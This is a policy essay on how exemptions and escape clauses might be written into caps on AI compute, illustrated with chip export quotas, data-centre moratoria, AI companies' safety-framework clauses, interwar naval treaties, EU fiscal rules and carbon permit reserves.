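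Most of that loss comes from a missed chance to give safety research more compute, not from faster capability research. In one comparison, the regulator fixes the safety share at 14.5 percent and leaves the capability share at 50 percent. Spillover then raises effective capability compute from 51 points at the starting shares to 52.9, which speeds up research by about 2 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without spillover. But faster progress also brings customers better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could take more compute from them for safety without exceeding the limit on lost service. A regulator who didn't know about it would take less than the limit allows.

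The AI Futures Project's plan is much more sensitive to spillover because it leaves only 5 points for capability research. If one fifth of 25 points spills over, that adds 5 points, which is a 10% increase on 50 but doubles 5. The tighter the limit on capability research, the more a regulator needs to know about how safety research contributes to capabilities.

Gan assumes that the regulator can see how a company uses its compute and can enforce the shares, and that the company has no aims of its own. The model therefore can't show how companies would respond to an exemption they could abuse. Real compute accounting is also less precise than the model requires. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, and its 6 percent estimate for safety relied on approximate labels.

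Gan's results also conflict with the advice to start with a small safety share and raise it later. In the model, the best plan at customers' expense starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and then reduces that share. Regulators could reconcile the two by testing the publication rules before the most dangerous period begins. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot now, with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

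### Dropping carve-outs that companies can game

The AI Futures Project also proposes letting companies use AI systems in AI research only if those systems finished training at least nine months earlier. Ideally, the rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but the drafters would drop these exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to game. Another option is to require the published safety share and ban companies from doing safety research with the rest of their compute, so that nobody could claim a safety purpose for unpublished work.

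Anthropic's wait lasts only 14 days, so staff have little reason to stretch its exemption for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. An exemption from that wait would be worth far more, because leading companies are often only a few months apart.

Someone outside the company would then have to check which work was really about safety. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, under the company's promise of access similar to an employee's. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that AI companies were not giving evaluators all the access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. When METR prepared an earlier report on risks at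 several companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers, according to Planned Obsolescence. Auditors under such limits would struggle to tell whether a company's safety label was accurate.

### Is the cap itself worth having?

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, raises doubts about the limit that such exemptions would soften. It calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It also found mixed evidence that automation was already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested faster progress, but as of August 2026, independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI did not.

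They would rather set thresholds for research activities likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute from that work to serving customers or to safety work. This would avoid the drawbacks of a cap in the meantime, but somebody would still have to define safety research. Fist and colleagues define it broadly enough to include work that makes society more resilient to AI. A model that finds software weaknesses so that engineers can fix them would presumably qualify, although attackers would want the same ability.

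Two of their criteria for good policy help in judging exemptions. A policy should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator likely to misuse its power. A loose test of purpose does badly on the first because it rewards the company most willing to call its research safety research. Case-by-case approval does badly on the second because officials could favor some companies over others. Giving every company an equal share does better on both.

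### If every developer claims the exemption

A law that exempted any work the developer itself called safety research would fail if every developer used the exemption. All of them would qualify, nobody could reject their claims, and the exempt work would have no limit. The draft treaty's exemptions could still work if every developer used them, but only if the agency could reject weak claims from many laboratories at once.

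A published safety share does not depend on rejecting claims, because it already assumes that every company will use it. As long as auditors can verify that 70 percent of a company's compute serves customers, its safety and capability research together cannot exceed 30 percent. By the square-root rule in Gan's main scenario, a company that abused the whole safety share would do research at about 77 percent of the pace it would reach with the 50 percent of compute that the scenario allows for research at full speed, so some of the slowdown would remain, though not much. If only a fifth of the safety work spilled over into capability research, the figure would be about 45 percent.

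Limiting research to a share of a company's compute does not stop that research from growing in absolute terms. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 5 percent of it after a year would equal 20 percent of the starting amount.

Shares also don't limit the size of a single training run. A company with a million H100s could put a quarter of them on one "safety" run. At full speed, those chips would take about 46 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, the level above which both Miotti and Aguirre would prohibit training. The company would have to publish the results, but by then the model would exist. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and tighten the shares if progress was too fast, but that response might also come too late. A ceiling on the size of every run, including safety runs, would prevent this but also rule out the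 safety experiments that need the largest models.

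## Who could plead hardship under a limit on computing?

Safety researchers would seek relief from a compute cap. Hardship claims might also come from a university short of chips, a town that wants a data centre on the site of a closed mill, a company losing customers to a rival, or a government that fears another country's AI. No general compute cap is in force, so no authority has ruled on such claims. But governments have limited chip exports, data centres and warships, and AI companies have written escape clauses into their own safety policies.

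### Small buyers and the chip quotas of 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule would have rationed exports of advanced AI chips by country. Eighteen close allies faced no limit, and China and other "countries of concern" stayed under much tighter controls. Every other country could buy the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government that aligned its export controls with those of the United States could double its limit.

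The rule exempted small buyers, so they did not have to plead hardship. A buyer could receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips did not count against the country's cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

Under this open exemption, ten unrelated buyers that each took the full allowance for three years would have received 51,000 chips, slightly more than the cap for the whole country. A company that passed a security review could buy even more, up to 320,000 chips over two years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these didn't count against the host country's cap either.

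Anthropic supported the rule but wanted a lower allowance for small buyers. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) noted that 1,700 H100s cost about $40 million and warned that orders of that size could contribute to smuggling. Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations* explained the concern that a buyer could place several orders, each just under the threshold.

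The drafters had already blocked the simplest version of this trick. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the allowance belonged to the ultimate parent company and covered everything it received from all sellers in a calendar year. Before each shipment, the buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and the seller had to send the bureau a copy within 30 days. Sellers also had to notify the bureau before shipments of about 200 H100s or more. They could not sell through distributors, according to *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters.

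A company therefore gained nothing by ordering through five subsidiaries or from five sellers. It could still split an order by taking 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January, or by concealing that it owned a buyer. Anthropic's comment describes Chinese firms setting up shell companies in third countries faster than American officials can track them. A false certificate was the most promising way to split an order, since the bureau would have learned about ownership mainly from the buyer's certificate.

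Nobody found out how well these safeguards would work. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and shortly before that date the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*). A year later, Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relayed a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while the government was not enforcing some of its controls. The subsidiaries didn't need to split orders or hide their owners, so the claim is not evidence about evasion, but it suggests how much demand an ownership test would have had to hold back.

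The safe size of a small-user exemption depends on the limit it belongs to. The exporters' notice describes the American allowance as well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. But 1,700 H100s running at full speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above that level. That treaty leaves only 16 H100s unmonitored, about a hundredth of the American allowance.

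### Projects that a moratorium stops

Hardship claims about computing have been most common at the local level, where hundreds of American towns and counties have paused data centre construction. Most acted because of electricity prices, water and noise rather than the dangers of AI. But a bill Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026 would halt construction nationwide until Congress protects the public from those dangers.

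*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counts at least 222 communities in 30 states that had paused data centres, solar or wind farms, or battery storage by April 2026. It also analyzes 348 moratorium texts, 83 percent of them about data centres. More than three quarters contained no exemption. About 9 percent exempted projects already approved, 6 percent let the local government waive the pause for a particular applicant, and 5 percent provided an appeal.

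Bommarito regards the lack of exemptions as the most common drafting fault and a legal risk, since a moratorium that wipes out an investor's reasonable expectations invites a lawsuit. Many local boards were probably in a hurry, since over half of the texts didn't define what they were restricting. Exemptions are also less necessary in short pauses than in permanent limits. The median moratorium lasted a year, a delay many projects can survive.

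Some local governments let builders plead hardship. New Orleans has the most elaborate procedure Bommarito found, with a $1,000 filing fee, six standards for judging the appeal and a decision within 120 days. A Florida county considered a simpler procedure in a draft in WWALS's *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda* (2026). An applicant would pay $350 and set out specific facts showing "extraordinary hardship". The county would advertise the application in a newspaper, and its board would decide after a public hearing.

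The criteria in the Florida draft mostly concern the past. The board would consider what permits the applicant had received before the moratorium, how much it had already spent, and whether the pause would leave it with large debts or, in the words of the draft WWALS published, "completely unable" to earn the return it could reasonably have expected from the site. A company that merely wants to build, and would profit from it, would have little to show under these criteria.

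Such a test limits the number of claimants differently from the zoning test in *Otto v. Steinhilber*, which required circumstances peculiar to one plot. Ten builders who had spent heavily before the moratorium might all qualify, but nobody could join them by spending money after it began. The danger is that builders who expect a moratorium will rush to pour foundations so that they have something to lose. The $350 fee would not deter anyone planning a data centre, but a hearing that the neighbours know about might, since their opposition is often the reason for the moratorium.

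Other governments avoid judging hardship by exempting projects by size or purpose. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause, which applies to certain environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The legislature had passed a bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order exempts centres used primarily for manufacturing, medical care or education, among other purposes. Commissioners in Durham County, North Carolina, considered a complete ban but exempted smaller centres to avoid stifling companies in the area's research parks, according to the county's *Board of County Commissioners Issue Temporary Moratorium*. The *Draft Enfield Data Center Moratorium Law* (2026), from the Town of Enfield in New York state, is stricter and would stop even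 applications submitted before it took effect.

### One paper mill in Maine

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April because it did not exempt a $550 million data centre project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

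According to the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills considered a moratorium appropriate and would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. The town's mill accounted for about 22 percent of its tax base when it closed in 2023. Jay had worked for two years on a project to replace the mill, which Mills expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She also argued that the project would do little of the harm the bill was meant to prevent, because it would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and grid connection.

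The director of one consumer group called Mills's concerns about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse", according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). But Mills had asked for an exemption process earlier in the session, so she didn't invent the objection after the bill passed. The legislature tried and failed to add one for projects in Jay and Sanford. It also failed to override her veto the following week, and Mills created an advisory council instead.

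The moratorium's supporters lost all of it because they refused to exempt a project or two. This resembles the argument that many countries would never have signed GATT without safeguards. The supporters had some reason to hold out, though. The mill's existing agreement with the power company provides 82 megawatts, four times the bill's threshold, and Sanford had already asked for an exemption too. Other towns with closed factories could have followed, unless the legislature had named the exempt projects in the law. LaGrange, Georgia, exempted a single project this way, listing it by address.

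### Lawsuits and three towers

Builders without an exemption can also go to court. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes how a developer sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack the power to zone. The county repealed its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. A hardship clause would not have resolved the dispute over the county's power. Such a clause might have helped Chatham County in North Carolina, where a company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data centre after the county confirmed in writing that the zoning allowed it. The Florida draft would send a claim like this to a hearing instead of a court.

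A builder may also avoid the limit by dividing its project, much as Maginative feared chip buyers would. Since 2022 the Netherlands has banned data centres with a grid connection of at least 70 megawatts and an area of at least 100,000 square metres, according to NL Times. A complex under construction in Amsterdam, which will have Microsoft as its only tenant, has a 78-megawatt connection. But the developer split it into three towers, and the province approved a separate permit for each, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*.

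According to Dutch News' *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026), the project could also go ahead because the developer had announced it in 2016, before the ban. Still, the case shows why the American chip rule counted purchases by parent company. A regulator that added together everything one company was building on a site would have treated the three towers as one data centre.

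### Developers that fall behind a rival

An AI company under a compute cap would most likely plead that a competitor was overtaking it. Several companies have already reserved the right to make this plea under their own safety policies, which limit what they may release or train without adequate protections.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", the company's announcement reads, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework attaches four conditions. OpenAI must:

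- rigorously confirm that the release has happened;
- judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

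Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other companies adopt them too. Meta's 2025 framework had a similar but less direct effect. Its threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a comparable model already on the market could bring Meta's own below the threshold.

The companies have two main reasons for these clauses. One is that their safeguards may achieve little once someone else has released an equally dangerous system without any. A criminal whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the other system instead, while OpenAI's legitimate users still face refusals. The other reason is competition. Rodriguez, who presents a podcast on AI risk, says a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. She expects this pressure to grow as AI takes over AI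 research, because a rival might then make several months' progress during a one-month pause.

When every company has an escape clause, one company's use of it can allow the next to use its own. Suppose the safeguards at three companies each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and each company may relax them when a rival about as capable as itself releases a model with weaker ones. A newcomer whose safeguards block only 50 percent catches up with the third-placed company but not with the other two. The third company lowers its safeguards to 60 percent. The second company now has a comparable rival with weaker safeguards, so it lowers its own to 70 percent, and the leader then lowers its to 80 percent. The newcomer's release has weakened the leader's safeguards, even though the newcomer was too far behind to affect the leader directly. In the threshold example, each exempted producer gave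 the next one grounds to claim in the same way.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival stops the chain from lowering every company to the newcomer's level. Under a clause that let companies match their rivals, all three would end up at 50 percent.

The condition on overall risk is weaker protection. Each company measures its contribution against a world in which the others have already relaxed. If each relaxation adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a severe incident, and no company considers half a point meaningful, the three together add one and a half. The Ohio farmer in *Wickard v. Filburn* could likewise have said that his wheat alone made no meaningful difference. The companies also decide for themselves whether they have met the conditions, so the only outside check on a claim is public criticism after the company announces it.

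A compute cap would remove part of a company's excuse that it has to keep up with its rivals, because the cap would bind them too. The company could still point to a competitor that cheats or, more importantly, one in a country that never signed.

### Battleships above the limit

Navies faced this problem between the world wars. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused to join that part of the treaty, and Britain worried about what they might build.

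Article 21, later known as the escalator clause, dealt with the worry. If a party believed that new ships built by an outsider materially affected its security, it could tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and then build it. The treaty required no proof, vote or waiting period. The other two could then increase their own tonnage in the same category proportionally.

Under that last provision, one party's claim automatically allowed the others to build more, even if they had suffered no hardship. If Britain built more ships in response to France, Japan could too. But the provision also gave the parties less reason to invent a threat, since a false claim would not have improved a navy's position against the other two. Britain used the clause in 1936, but only to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it should have scrapped.

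Japan walked out of the next conference, and in March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty without it. The new treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage and restricted the size of each ship, just as most proposed compute caps restrict the size of each training run. A battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns of no more than 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches unless every signatory of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 accepted 14 by April 1937, and it did rise because Japan refused.

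The escalator clause for ship size, Article 25, was more demanding than the 1930 clause. It applied only if a country outside the treaty had authorized, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to state exactly how far it meant to exceed the limits and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the excess to a minimum, and none of them could go ahead until three months had passed.

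By early 1938 the three governments suspected that Japan was building oversized battleships. In February they asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan declined. They gave notice on 31 March and on 30 June signed a protocol that raised the limit for all three by 29 percent, to 45,000 tons. But Britain planned to stop at 40,000 tons, and France intended to stay at 35,000 as long as no other European power went higher.

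Every party could claim the exemption, and all three did so together, which raised the ceiling but did not remove it. Bagwell and Staiger's model of claims that carry no penalty predicts the same outcome for tariffs, although here consultation probably helped to keep the new ceiling down. War broke out 14 months later, too soon to tell whether the limit of 45,000 tons would have lasted.

The three governments also had to guess at the size of Japan's new battleships. The first, the *Yamato*, displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, but Japan hid its construction so well that the governments set their new limit almost a third below its displacement. Inspectors who cannot enter an outsider's data centres would have similar trouble judging how far a member of a compute agreement needs to exceed its cap.

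### Leaving a compute agreement

The naval powers could exceed a limit and remain in the treaty, but proposals for AI agreements have dealt more with withdrawal than with exceptions of this kind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute that the NATO countries and China have signed. He assumes that a country outside the agreement has some capacity to develop frontier AI, and that members have no technical means of switching off each other's chips. A member that broke the cap would mainly risk its reputation.

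Finke recommends that any member be able to withdraw because of extraordinary events, after four months' notice. He bases the notice period on how long the members would have to respond to an outsider. Suppose a country that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt frontier data centre allows 12 months, but the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months. A member that gives notice when construction starts would therefore be free of the cap by the time the outsider could begin training.

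Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. In a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, only about 28 percent have a shorter period. The table gives some well-known cases.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, ending the treaty in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | three months | North Korea in 2003, though many members do not recognize it |
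| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | six months | United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | three months | nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | one year | United States, twice |

Finke warns that construction times may fall, especially if the agreement restricts data centres small enough to build quickly. This matters a great deal for the strictest proposals, because his figure assumes a cap at roughly what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider could reach the limit in twelve days with a thousand H100s, which would fit into an existing building. Four months' notice would then leave members bound long after the outsider had passed them. Monitoring chip sales could compensate by warning members earlier.

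The notice period also gives the other countries time to prepare. If the United States announced that it was leaving, China would be unlikely to wait four months before planning its own next training run. If an agreement depended on those two countries, the withdrawal of either would probably end it, whereas the escalator clause of 1936 kept the three navies under a common limit.

Finke would include the right to withdraw only because a country outside the agreement might catch up. Otherwise he would leave it out, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty, which no party could leave before the end of 1936, and the disputes over North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and America's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He also considers "extraordinary events" a poor test, because they are hard to verify and are weak evidence of whether AI has become safer.

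Even without the clause, a state could sometimes withdraw. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, provided that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. Finke thinks a realistic chance of an outsider overtaking the members is a likely example. But members could hardly call that danger unforeseen if the treaty's drafters had discussed it. They would also be arguing over the plea during a crisis, whereas a clause with a fixed notice period would at least settle the timing in advance.

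### Would a slowdown cost the United States its lead?

The plea that a rival is catching up assumes that the rival will keep its pace if the leader slows down. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, disputes this, arguing that the United States could probably slow its AI development and stay ahead of China, even without an agreement.

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, according to measurements by Epoch AI. A ChinaTalk article suggests that the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often hold back their best models for a while before releasing them. Chinese companies progress quickly partly because they follow closely behind. They train their models on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation), buy training materials once these have become cheap, and adopt methods that others have already proved.

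The Institute for Progress estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of those months through distillation. If American companies delayed the release of each new model by an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to copy it, and the gap might hardly change.

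Limits on compute would set the United States back more, but less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. American companies that gave up half of their compute would lose about that much. A fixed cap would set them back further, since China's compute would keep growing below the cap. If Chinese compute doubled every year while American compute stayed the same, the whole compute advantage would be gone in four years.

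Whether China would also slow down depends on how much it keeps learning from American models. Anthropic believes its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even if distillers cannot read a model's reasoning, they can still record what it does when it writes and tests software. Better defences would widen America's lead at the start of a slowdown, but they would also make China's progress more independent, so an American pause would slow it less.

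These estimates affect when a government could reasonably plead hardship. Suppose the United States stops improving its models under an agreement that China has not joined, and China is seven months behind. If China keeps its full pace, it catches up in seven months. If withdrawal requires four months' notice, the United States would have to give notice within three months of signing to be out of the agreement by then. If the loss of new American models halved China's pace, China would need 14 months to catch up, and the United States could wait ten months before giving notice.

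A government that expected the first case would be tempted to give notice almost at once, based on a forecast. Such forecasts are uncertain because Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk's correction for models that companies hold back is the author's own estimate. An error of two months in either direction would equal half of the notice period.

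## How should an escape clause be written?

The drafter of an escape clause has to decide what counts as hardship, where the extra output comes from, what the claimant gives up in return and who judges the claim. Steelmakers, refiners and navies argued for years over these points, which the drafters of their limits could have settled in advance. The right choices depend partly on the harm the limit is meant to prevent, so a clause that worked for steel could be dangerous in a compute cap.

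### Harder hit than the others

A hardship test can be absolute or relative. An absolute test might exempt any producer whose profit has fallen by at least 30 percent. A relative test might exempt any producer whose profit has fallen at least three times as much as the median producer's. Suppose that in an ordinary year the median producer's profit falls by 10 percent, and one unlucky producer's falls by 35 percent, which passes both tests. Then fuel prices jump, and every producer's profit falls by between 30 and 40 percent. All of them now pass the absolute test, but none passes the relative test.

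A relative test answers the collapse argument most directly, because no more than half of the producers can have a loss above the median. But it can deny relief to a nearly bankrupt firm merely because its competitors are nearly bankrupt too. It also requires data on every competitor, which EPA said it lacked for American refineries. The lack of data is less of a problem where the regulator already collects the same accounts from every producer. The unfairness is harder to justify unless producers have another way to get relief from a hardship they share.

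### When a shock hits everyone

If ten producers each have a quota of 70 tonnes and need 10 percent more, granting ten separate claims raises the total to 770 tonnes, and so does a single decision to raise every quota. The single decision is cheaper and doesn't favor the producers with the best lawyers. More importantly, whoever makes it has to consider whether 770 tonnes is acceptable, while an official judging one claim for 7 tonnes can easily avoid that question.

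The European Union's fiscal rules ran into trouble here because their drafters had defined a shared emergency too narrowly. The rules limit how fast each member government can increase its spending, and since 2024 they have contained two escape clauses. The general clause covers a deep recession across the EU or the euro area, and the national clause covers a shock to one country (Bruegel, 2025). In March 2025 the European Commission wanted governments to spend more on defence because of Russia's war against Ukraine. The war affected every member, but there was no recession, so the general clause did not apply. The Commission therefore invited all 27 governments to use the national clause together (*Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact*, 2025).

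A government that does so may exceed its spending path from 2025 to 2028 by the amount its defence spending has risen, up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year. Any other overspending still counts against it. Spain became the 18th country to get this relief in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats* (2026). Italy became the 19th in November.

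So a ground that every member could satisfy raised the limit by a known amount rather than removing it. Eight governments, including those of France and the Netherlands, were still not using the relief. The relief only permits them to spend, and they would have to borrow the money at interest.

The restriction to defence has held less well. In 2026 the EU extended the clause to energy security, with limits of 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total (Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility*, 2026). The chair of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, called the plan a "bad signal" that, in his view, implied the EU could reinterpret its rules whenever a crisis broke out (Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*). The extension also produced some odd boundaries. Greece intends to use the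 clause for a 45-million-euro energy upgrade of 246 schools and childcare centres. But it can't use the clause for teachers' pay, although its schools are short of teachers (Demopoulou's *The School of the Unfortunate*, 2026).

Still, the energy spending has to fit within the original 1.5 percent, so the first attempt to widen the clause left the ceiling unchanged. Nobody has yet tested the end date. If Italy uses its full allowance, its deficit in 2028 would be 1.1 percent of GDP above the original path, according to Commission projections reported in Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia*, and it would need a further budget adjustment once the relief ended. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, expects much of the pressure to fall on social spending from 2029. Governments facing such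 cuts will have good reason to ask for more time, and the Council, which represents them, may extend the relief any number of times while the emergency lasts, by up to a year each time.

The drafters would not have had to stretch a national clause if they had defined a shared emergency by the number of countries it affected instead of by its cause. A rule could stop individual relief and start a review of the limit once more than half of the parties proved serious hardship. This would cover a war, a fuel shortage or something nobody had thought of. But a review gives the whole industry one decision to lobby. Drafters can make lobbying harder by requiring the same majority to loosen the limit as to adopt it, and by giving any change an end date.

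### Permits for sale

An escape clause can also let a party exceed its limit by paying, without proving hardship. Rosendorff and Milner worked out the theory of this arrangement for tariffs, and in emissions trading economists call it a safety valve. In *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy* (2002, journal version 2004), Jacoby and Ellerman describe a regulator that offers to sell unlimited extra permits at a price announced in advance. Suppose a government issues 100 permits of one ton each, and a cold winter would push their price from $40 to $90. If the government sells extra permits at $60, firms might buy eight. Emissions would then rise to 108 tons, and no firm would pay more than $60 per permit.

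How closely firms keep to a cap depends on the price of exceeding it. The US program against acid rain initially charged $2,000 for each ton of sulphur dioxide without a permit, far above the expected cost of cutting a ton, so firms had little reason to exceed the cap. Denmark charged its power companies only about $5 for each excess ton of carbon dioxide, and Jacoby and Ellerman thought the companies would often pay it. They described the Danish scheme as more a tax with tradable exemptions than a cap.

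Whether the number of extra permits needs a limit depends on how the harm grows. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, and one year's emissions add little to the total, so each extra ton does about the same damage. If a ton does $60 of damage and a permit for it costs $60, a firm buys the permit only when cutting the ton would cost more than the damage, so the regulator doesn't need to know in advance how many permits it will sell.

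The regulator does need to know whether the harm jumps at some point, as when a lake rises above its dam. If the regulator fixes the price, buyers choose the quantity, and if cutting emissions turns out to be more expensive than expected, they may emit enough to pass that point. Jacoby and Ellerman saw no evidence in 2002 that the climate was near such a point. In AI, a few more ordinary training runs would speed up progress slightly, and a regulator could put a price on that. But a high price wouldn't prevent a run that might produce an uncontrollable system, because a rich developer could still pay it.

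Environmental groups have opposed unlimited sales even for carbon dioxide. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, wrote that "a safety valve destroys the cap" because nobody could then be sure that emissions would fall far enough. Jacoby and Ellerman report the further objection that a safety valve gives firms less reason to innovate or to save permits for expensive years.

Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, proposed a compromise in which the regulator sells extra permits only from a limited reserve. American states have adopted versions of it. The table compares California's current rules with those that the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a scheme for power stations in the north-eastern states, will apply from 2027. The Californian figures are for 2026 and come from the *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve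 Notice* (2025) and *Cost Containment Information*, both published by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the state's scheme. The RGGI figures come from RGGI.

| | California | North-eastern states |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve prices | $65.31 and $83.92 | $19.50 and $29.25 |
| Permits in reserve | 66.8 million and 89.5 million | about 11.75 million a year at each price |
| Where the permits come from | inside the cap | on top of the cap |
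| When the reserve is empty | firms short of permits can buy what they need at $102.52 | no further release |

California's reserve is a closed exemption, but CARB staff reported in January 2026 that no firm had ever bought from it or at the price ceiling. The August 2026 auction settled at $32.48, half the reserve's lowest price, according to CARB's *California and Quebec release summary results from 48th joint cap-and-trade allowance auction*. The lack of purchases is therefore better evidence that the cap has been loose than that the escape clause works well.

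A promise to make up for an exemption later is easy to drop before anyone has to keep it. California required CARB to spend the revenue from sales at its price ceiling on cutting at least one ton elsewhere for every ton sold, so that the sales would not raise total emissions. A 2025 law allowed the legislature to use the money for other purposes, such as household energy rebates, and CARB's staff proposed deleting the requirement.

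The north-eastern reserve is open, meaning that its permits add to the cap. Rhode Island's regulation describes them as "separate from and additional to" the state's ordinary budget. Under RGGI's planned reductions, the cap will fall to about 9 million tons in 2037, some 89 percent below its 2025 level. The reserve will stay the same size, so by 2037 it will be more than two and a half times as large as the cap. If power companies buy the whole reserve every year, the total supply of permits will fall by only 60 percent. The market-analysis firm cCarbon (2026) forecasts that companies will draw on both parts of the reserve every year from 2027. If that is right, they will treat the reserve as part of the ordinary limit. The drafters could have prevented this by making the reserve a fixed percentage of the cap.

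Most safety valves have another weakness: they only loosen the limit. *A Symmetric Safety Valve* argues that in most important cases of unstable permit prices, the price collapsed rather than spiked, and it recommends a minimum price as well as a maximum. The north-eastern states will sell no permits below $9 in 2027 and will withdraw any left unsold. A compute regulator could similarly cancel any part of its reserve that nobody needed that year.

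Countries that trade permits with one another also have to agree on the price at which their governments sell extra permits. Otherwise, Jacoby and Ellerman warn, buyers would go to whichever government charged the least, and its price would apply in all the countries.

### Paying now or repaying later

A regulator can treat relief as a loan instead of charging money for it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its target in the first period owed 1.3 tons in the second for every excess ton. Under the same rule, a developer with a yearly share of 100 units that used 110 this year would have 87 next year. Over the two years it would use 197 units instead of 200, more than making up for the excess.

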